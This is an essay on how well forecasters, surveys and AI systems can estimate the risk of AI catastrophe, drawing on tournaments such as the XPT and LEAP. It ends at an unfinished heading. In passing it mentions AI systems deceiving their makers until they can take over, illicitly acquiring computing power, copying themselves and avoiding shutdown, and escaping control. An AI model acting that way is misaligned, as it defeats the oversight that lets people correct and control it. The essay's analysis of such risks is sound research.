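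Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that forecasts of quantities such as rainfall can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about extremes. To test the extremes, they check how often the outcome passes a high threshold and, separately, how far beyond it the outcome goes. An ordinary average score is a poor substitute for these checks, because it may barely change even when a forecast is badly wrong about extremes. Meteorologists can make these checks because they have years of heavy rain on record.

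Very small estimates are also unreliable because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. Someone might calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, but admit a 1% chance that she has misunderstood how it would happen, in which case she would put the chance at one in 1,000. Her overall estimate should then be about one in 91,000, eleven times her calculation, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. She could defend one in a million only if she were extraordinarily sure of her argument.

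### Taleb and Tetlock on tail risk

Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, and Philip Tetlock, a leader of the research on superforecasters, have had a bad-tempered exchange over whether we can learn anything about extreme events from success in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called the superforecasting research a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks.

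Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answered that this had never been its purpose. The American intelligence agency that sponsored the tournaments wanted better forecasts on questions whose answers would soon be known, and the organisers chose events that experts thought were between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and his co-authors concede good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody had tested how fast it falls.

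But they also argue that Taleb can't avoid estimating probabilities. Societies don't have the resources to guard against every conceivable disaster, so they have to decide which stories to take seriously, and that requires at least an unspoken estimate of how likely each one is. Otherwise anyone with a frightening story about genetically modified crops or a particle collider could veto the technology.

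Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reply in *The Probability Conflation* that the chance of passing a threshold is different from the expected loss beyond it. For example, two dangers might each have a 1% chance of killing more than 10 million people, but when they pass that threshold, the first kills 12 million on average and the second kills 500 million. A forecaster who judges both chances perfectly would give each danger the same 1%, although the expected deaths are 120,000 for the first and 5 million for the second.

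The gap can be very large for losses with "fat tails", where a few extreme cases account for most of the total. In the simplest such model, the loss that has probability P of being exceeded is proportional to P^(−1/α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is one half, a tenfold error in the probability becomes a hundredfold error in the size of the loss. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for wars and pandemics. They add that a word such as "war" can cover 200 deaths or a million. Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, but the objection still holds for losses below that limit.

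It applies strongly to an AI harm event, which could kill fifty people or billions. The experts' 62% probability of such an event by 2050 is almost no guide to how many deaths to expect. It applies much less to extinction, which has a precise definition and kills almost everyone. For extinction, the difficulty is estimating the probability, and Tetlock and colleagues don't say tournaments have shown that anyone can accurately estimate a chance of 0.38%. Extreme value theory, the statistics Taleb prefers, wouldn't supply that probability either, because it extrapolates from large past losses and AI has caused none.

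Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would help anyone in practice. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Both questions are fair. A tenfold change is much more likely than a two-point change to make a precaution worthwhile, but nobody has shown that forecasters can reliably detect a tenfold change in the risk of an AI catastrophe.

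### Forecasts that nobody can grade in time

If AI drives humanity extinct before 2100, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, the scores will come too late to help anyone decide what to do in the 2020s. Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was right, because it is only 1.1 times as likely under a 1% risk as under a 10% risk. If humanity survives, the lowest forecast will get the best score whatever the true risk was. Researchers have therefore looked for something they can score sooner.

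*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing accurate forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. She can't see the other team's forecasts, but she expects its members to be careful, so her best strategy should be to estimate the truth as well as she can and assume they will do the same.

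This depends on what the forecasters expect of one another. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the work, and that careful work leads to one answer, their only sensible choice is to do the work too.

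The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including Covid cases and oil prices. Some could win a bonus for coming closest to the truth, others for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group's bonuses were random. By the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. By a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, those predicting the panel's forecasts did slightly worse than those predicting the truth.

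All ten questions were resolved within a month, and people had plenty of data to work from. When forecasting extinction by AI, though, two teams might agree only because they share a misconception, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge. If each team expects the other to say about 0.4% because earlier superforecasters did, both will win their prizes whether the true chance is 0.004% or 40%.

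The method can also discourage originality. A forecaster who has read an important article that the other team has probably missed is better off ignoring it. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams may work for facts, but they wouldn't help someone with a sound argument that most of her colleagues have heard and rejected.

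Another substitute is to ask about early indicators, events that should become more likely if a catastrophe is on the way and whose outcomes will be known within a few years. A good indicator must be informative and reasonably likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but is too improbable to be of much use. A naval skirmish is far more likely but would change the risk very little.

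They suggest arranging such questions in a tree. Forecasters might first say whether AI will pass a demanding programming test by 2030, then how fast the world economy will grow in each case, and finally how likely an AI catastrophe is on each branch. The test is a useful first question if the later answers depend heavily on its result and forecasters agree about those answers. Asking whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would be useless, because the result wouldn't change the later answers.

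Suppose a forecaster gives an indicator a 30% chance of appearing, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it appears and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate has to be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%, and she has to move to 10% or 1% once she knows whether the indicator appeared. This makes her reasoning visible and stops her from explaining away the result. But only the 30% ever gets scored, not the two figures that link the indicator to the catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* still lists the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question, and forecasts for 2100 look much further ahead.

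Conditional questions can also mislead people about causes. In 2020 a forecaster who was sure that masks saved lives might still have predicted more Covid deaths if the government required masks than if it didn't, because governments were more likely to require them in a bad epidemic. In the same way, someone could give AI catastrophe a higher chance if strict AI laws are passed, because a frightening accident would be the most likely reason to pass them. Researchers can ask forecasters to imagine that the laws take effect immediately and everything else stays the same. The answer is then about the laws' effect, but researchers can't score it because no one can observe that imaginary world.

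### Whether there is a correct number

A more radical objection is that there is no single correct probability. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a probability "canonical" if the available evidence forces all reasonable theories to give roughly the same figure. The chance that a particular asteroid hits the Earth is canonical because each new observation of its orbit narrows the possibilities for all astronomers, even if they began with different guesses.

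The post argues that AI is different because people disagree about the mechanism. One theory is that capable systems will deceive their makers until they can take over, and another is that institutions will keep them in check. If both theories predict the same ordinary progress up to the present, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and everyone's prior stays the same. New evidence may even increase the disagreement. When a model finds many software flaws, one person may conclude that it is a dangerous hacker, and another that it could help repair the world's computers.

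A critic replied with the example of aliens who see a moon-sized object heading for their planet. No such object has ever hit it, but the aliens know enough physics to expect a catastrophe. The post's author accepted this because the aliens agree about how collisions work. The critic also thought that an ideal reasoner could settle the dispute about AI from the ample evidence that already exists about algorithms, economics and politics. The author replied that even a lot of evidence is useless if the rival theories predict all of it equally well.

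That reply is right when two theories make identical predictions, but real theories seldom do. People who expected AI systems to behave badly in tests and people who didn't gave the observed misbehaviour different probabilities, and even a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves an estimate a little. A proof about ideal reasoners can't establish whether such evidence will accumulate fast enough for the two sides to agree, because that is a factual question.

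The post also argues that no observer could ever confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", which some writers count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity might recover later. This is a good reason to avoid that definition in surveys. The argument doesn't apply to a population below 5,000 or the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, because people could in principle count these.

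Even if the argument about evidence succeeds, some numbers are still better than others. The author says the probability is undetermined only within a range, whose width depends on how much the rival theories differ. The argument is mainly a reason not to treat one forecaster's 2% as a measurement that others must accept.

As a remedy, the author proposes that rival camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on which way each sign should move their estimates. Otherwise, each camp could find a reason after the event why its own theory had predicted it.

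## How forecasters have done on AI, and what they say about catastrophe

In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters who disagreed about AI answered the same questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century. The organisers wanted to know whether accuracy on the short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to believe. Some of the short-term questions now have answers.

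### The tournament of 2022

At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. The figures reflect opinion in 2022, since everyone stopped forecasting a month before ChatGPT came out.

Hadshar summarises the arguments that teams recorded from their members. Doubters said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would fight back. Worried participants replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether the danger would deter people from handing critical systems over to AI or the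 gain in efficiency would tempt them to do it.

After four months of this, the two groups' views had barely changed. Karger and colleagues think that would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. The difference between near and distant forecasts could also arise without this bias, because someone who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses people should give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

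For the distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's answers. Those who did best were less worried about extinction. The median estimate was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. The best predictors of other people's answers are not necessarily the best judges of the risk. Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts, and they may simply have known their friends' opinions.

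### The first 38 answers

By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, and they published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
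| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But general improvements in language models helped produce all four, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

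Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

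Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. The educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile of the tournament. Some of that gap may come from effort, because tournament participants had months to research and revise their answers.

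Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians probably did a little better than predicting no change, but they didn't beat extending the trend.

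A lay person judging the next few years of AI would therefore do well to start from the recent trend and the median of many informed forecasts, and to give less weight to her own impression or one famous person's prediction. A forecast of "no change" would be a poor guide to AI's abilities, since it would have been wrong about every result in the table.

The scores are much less help in judging forecasts of extinction. Participants who had done well on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks than those who had done badly, and all the correlations were close to zero. Luck could have hidden a moderate link, because nearly all the participants were skilled and 38 questions are too few to rank skilled people reliably. Some people's guesses about extinction may still be better than others', but these scores can't show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate.

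More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly everything people can do with their minds. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed this, and experts gave 9%.

### Underrated progress and underrated risk

The superforecasters expected slow progress in AI, but it was fast, and more capable AI is presumably more dangerous, so they may also have underrated the danger. Some of the tournament's participants answered a follow-up survey that helps to show how strong this argument is. Respondents had to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, with AGI defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly as that would.

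| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the top row differ from the tournament's main results because only some participants answered the follow-up, including 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts.

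The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled, to 1%, when they assumed that AGI was coming, so their doubts about progress had lowered it. That was still only half of the experts' estimate without the assumption. Agreeing about AGI would have narrowed the gap between the groups from ninefold to sixfold. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after AGI, and olympiad medals and benchmark scores are little evidence of that.

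A person who was wrong about AI progress may be wrong about its consequences for the same reason. Someone who thought in 2022 that AI would struggle with olympiad problems may also have overestimated how hard it would find the logistics of killing millions of people. She should now put less trust in the argument that these logistics make a catastrophe unlikely. Fast progress does not weaken the argument that an AI would have little reason to pursue people in remote places, because that argument depends on the AI's goals.

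The chance of catastrophe also depends on how governments and companies respond, and people who forecast the technology well may not be good at predicting those responses. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's technical predictions mostly held up, including that programs trained to predict text would become chatbots and then agents, but he was mostly wrong about politics and culture.

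### What experts said in 2026

LEAP's ninth round, in May and June 2026, asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe in two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

| AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
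|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the scenario where AI progresses rapidly, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. Optimists and pessimists both argued that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

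A reader can combine the two columns if she knows how likely each future is. If she considers only these two and gives the rapid one a 30% chance, her estimate for 2100 is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If she then raises the 30% to 80% because of news about AI, her estimate rises to 8.4%, although she has learned nothing new about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

For LEAP's first report, published in 2025, experts estimated what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that the rapid-progress scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the report wrongly presented as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and that most of the others will choose a slower one, should answer 23% even if she thinks the rapid scenario has almost no chance of being the panel's main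 choice. Similarly, a pollster may expect a candidate to get 45% of the vote and be nearly certain that he will lose. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected the report to describe 23% as the expected share of the panel.

LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, without any assumption about AI progress. That is lower than the 12% the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI improved much faster in between than forecasters expected. The XPT figure came from about 30 AI specialists, while LEAP's panel is far larger and includes many economists and policy researchers, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

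Definitions matter even more when comparing LEAP with MIT's study. The experts in MIT's study gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm by 2030, while LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe by the same year a 0.3% chance. MIT's study set a far lower threshold for catastrophe and reported means instead of medians.

### Who changed their minds

LEAP also put one question to its panel twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. It asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale of technologies that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

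| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In nine months the superforecasters closed about half the gap between themselves and the experts, while their gap with the public doubled. The level they most often thought most likely rose from a "technology of the decade" in 2025 to a "technology of the century" in 2026. However, about three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

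The scale measures importance, so a cure for cancer and a deadly pandemic could both score highly. Superforecasters, who had raised their expectations most, were also the most hopeful, with 70% expecting AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. They also gave an AI harm event the highest probability of the three groups. This is consistent with their optimism, because a person can expect AI to kill fifty people in an accident and still do far more good than harm.

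Even the new forecasts soon looked too low. In the same round, respondents forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. The public's median forecast was 3 hours, the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

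### AI systems as forecasters

Lay people can now also ask an AI for a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing set of questions about real events. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from platforms where people bet or forecast on the news. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had caught up.

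In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) explains that a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Harford calls a score of 68.9 much better than guesswork and much worse than omniscience. A forecaster could get it by giving a 68.9% chance to each event in a list of events that all happened.

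Parity here means the institute couldn't detect a difference. The p-value for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The result is compatible with equal skill, but also with a modest difference either way.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise, and the AI systems answered different questions later. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were, but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also suspected the AI systems of relying on other people's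 work. On questions from betting and forecasting platforms, the systems could see the current market price, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much forecasters improved on the price they had seen. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without the price, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 on these questions, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and their median forecast and Cassi AI's system came closest to beating the prices. The objection is therefore much stronger against ordinary models than against the best system.

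The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest margin is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still finished above every AI system. The contest also avoids a problem that *AI forecasting in 2026* finds in earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters, because nobody knew the answers in advance. In the earlier work, researchers had tested models on events that had already happened, and information about the outcomes may have leaked into the models' sources.

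Together, these results make it likely that the best AI systems forecast ordinary events about as well as very good humans. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he has changed his mind since a year earlier, when he wrote that they couldn't compete, though he now works with a company that makes such systems. He writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

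### What AI systems say about catastrophe

In September 2026 the institute began publishing AI systems' estimates of the largest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates weekly. Each of several leading models searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. At the launch there were four models, and the headline figure was their median. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the figures of 10 September with the answers that LEAP's experts had given to a similar question a few months earlier:

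| AI catastrophe | Four AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts were also higher than the experts' for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, at 19% against 10%. Their forecast for an AI catastrophe within 12 months was 0.01%.

The models' forecasts differed. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Since the median was 6%, the other two must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was the outlier. With only four models, replacing one could move the median noticeably. All four came from two companies, so they may share training methods and mistakes.

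The institute offers the models' success on ForecastBench as a reason to take these figures seriously. That success gives the figures some support, but the skill may not carry over to forecasting catastrophe. De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage is that it can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates and detailed analysis, but nobody has a base rate for AI catastrophe. There is no market price for a model to start from either. The models may have relied instead on estimates that experts and superforecasters have already published, which a web search can turn up. If they did, their answers partly repeat those forecasts and shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

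Some direct evidence also suggests that AI forecasters do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the institute had tested models on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Weakness on conditional questions matters because most routes to an AI catastrophe are chains of conditions, and forecasting them involves questions such as whether people could regain control of a powerful system if it escaped.

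The institute's researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can forecast the effects of a decision. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, which nobody can do with history. This should help show whether a model can tell causes from coincidences. Success would still be only modest evidence that a model can forecast the effects of AI itself, because the game's rules are fixed and AI may change how the world works.

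### Forecasting AI itself

AI progress has been unusually hard to predict, even for good forecasters. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human forecasters and AI systems gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in September. LEAP's experts had also expected slower progress. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040.

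Alexander notes that some experts don't think these failures reveal a special weakness. Even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised, and misses tend to cluster because one unexpectedly good generation of models can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. But nearly all the misses have been in the same direction, which is harder to explain as luck.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. A reader who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have been quite accurate. This is evidence against discounting those leaders' forecasts because they have something to sell. But the comparison covers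 a single period of fast progress, when anyone who always predicts fast progress would look accurate. Todd had also argued for short timelines himself, although he found that his own forecasts had been too slow.

The forecasters who expected the fastest progress have revised their dates as well. The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Kokotajlo, publishes regular estimates of when AI will take over the work of AI companies. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed.

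Less than three months later, the forecasts had changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider a more demanding milestone, when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, they all said it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

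Their main reason was a report from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

The new date depends on an uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed were anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Several simpler methods also pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they too extend recent trends, so they would all be wrong if progress slowed.

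Someone whose forecasts are calibrated shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise them. If she expects next month's news to make her predicted date earlier, she should move it now. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters have been learning too slowly, though the AI Futures Project's August update shows that its estimates don't jump to earlier dates every time.

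Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, is much more sceptical. He places such forecasts in a long line of prophecies of doom, and thinks that charts and simulations make the modern ones seem more objective than they are. He cites World3, a computer model from the 1970s that predicted environmental collapse from overpopulation. A calculated date can indeed look more solid than the guesses that went into it, but a forecast for 2027 is far easier to check than most prophecies. It will have failed if the leading companies still depend on human researchers at the end of that year.

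LEAP's experts estimated the risk of catastrophe five months before this revision. They put it at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, so someone who accepts the new dates should give more weight to the 10% and less to the 2%. She would then be relying on the experts' judgement of what very capable AI would do, the part of their forecast that nobody has been able to score.

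## What changes a lay estimate, and what might improve it

If a man raises his estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 20% after watching a documentary, researchers can measure the change that same evening. But they can't tell whether the new estimate is more or less accurate, because they have no outcome to compare it with.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience answered the same questions before and after.

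In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The group's median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 did not change. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most. Of these 15 people, nine (60%) moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answers rose from 17% to 28%.

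The event clearly persuaded some of its audience, but the survey can't show that anyone became better calibrated. It had no comparison group, and an equally able sceptic might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction. If people's estimates follow the last speaker they heard, at least one of those two talks would leave its audience further from the truth and more confident in their estimates.

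A listener can allow for a speaker's skill by asking how likely the talk would have been to convince her if its conclusion were false. Going from 50% to 70% is justified only if the talk was about 2.3 times as likely to convince her if its conclusion is true as if it is false. If a skilled speaker would convince her 90% of the time when he is right and 75% when he is wrong, this likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and she should go from 50% to about 55%. She might reasonably go further if the talk taught her facts she could check herself.

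Before the event, people who had read a lot about the danger gave about the same estimates as people who had read little. If hearing the arguments permanently raised estimates, the well-read group should have started higher. The effect may wear off, or people may later hear counterarguments. Those who had read little may also have been unusually worried to begin with, since everyone there had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title.

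### What people will act on

Campaigners often want to know which message will get people to act, but that is little evidence of what people believe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction did worst.

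Someone who thinks extinction fairly likely could still pick the message about jobs, because a petition seems more likely to save jobs than to prevent extinction. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message may be fairly compelling. Three messages are a small sample of what one could say about extinction, and a single badly received message, about an AI therapist, pulled down the whole mental health theme.

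Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic to mobilise the public. They argue that vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, will make AI a political issue regardless of how common such cases are. That may be good advice for a campaign, but people who have seen a lot of such campaigning have reason to distrust their own sense of how often these harms occur.

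### Eight weeks of argument

The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration of 2023 had far more time than the Harvard audience, and they heard both sides at length. The Forecasting Research Institute had chosen them because they disagreed. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. Eight weeks later the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Even that small change was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

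Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought the two sides to agreement.

Both the concerned group and the sceptics put the chance at about 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

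The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. For both groups, another highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds.

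Scientists in other fields also tend to keep their theories after working with an opponent. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. A lay person with no public position to defend may change her mind more easily, as the newcomers at Harvard did. But she can't count on a longer debate to settle the matter.

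### What works on ordinary questions

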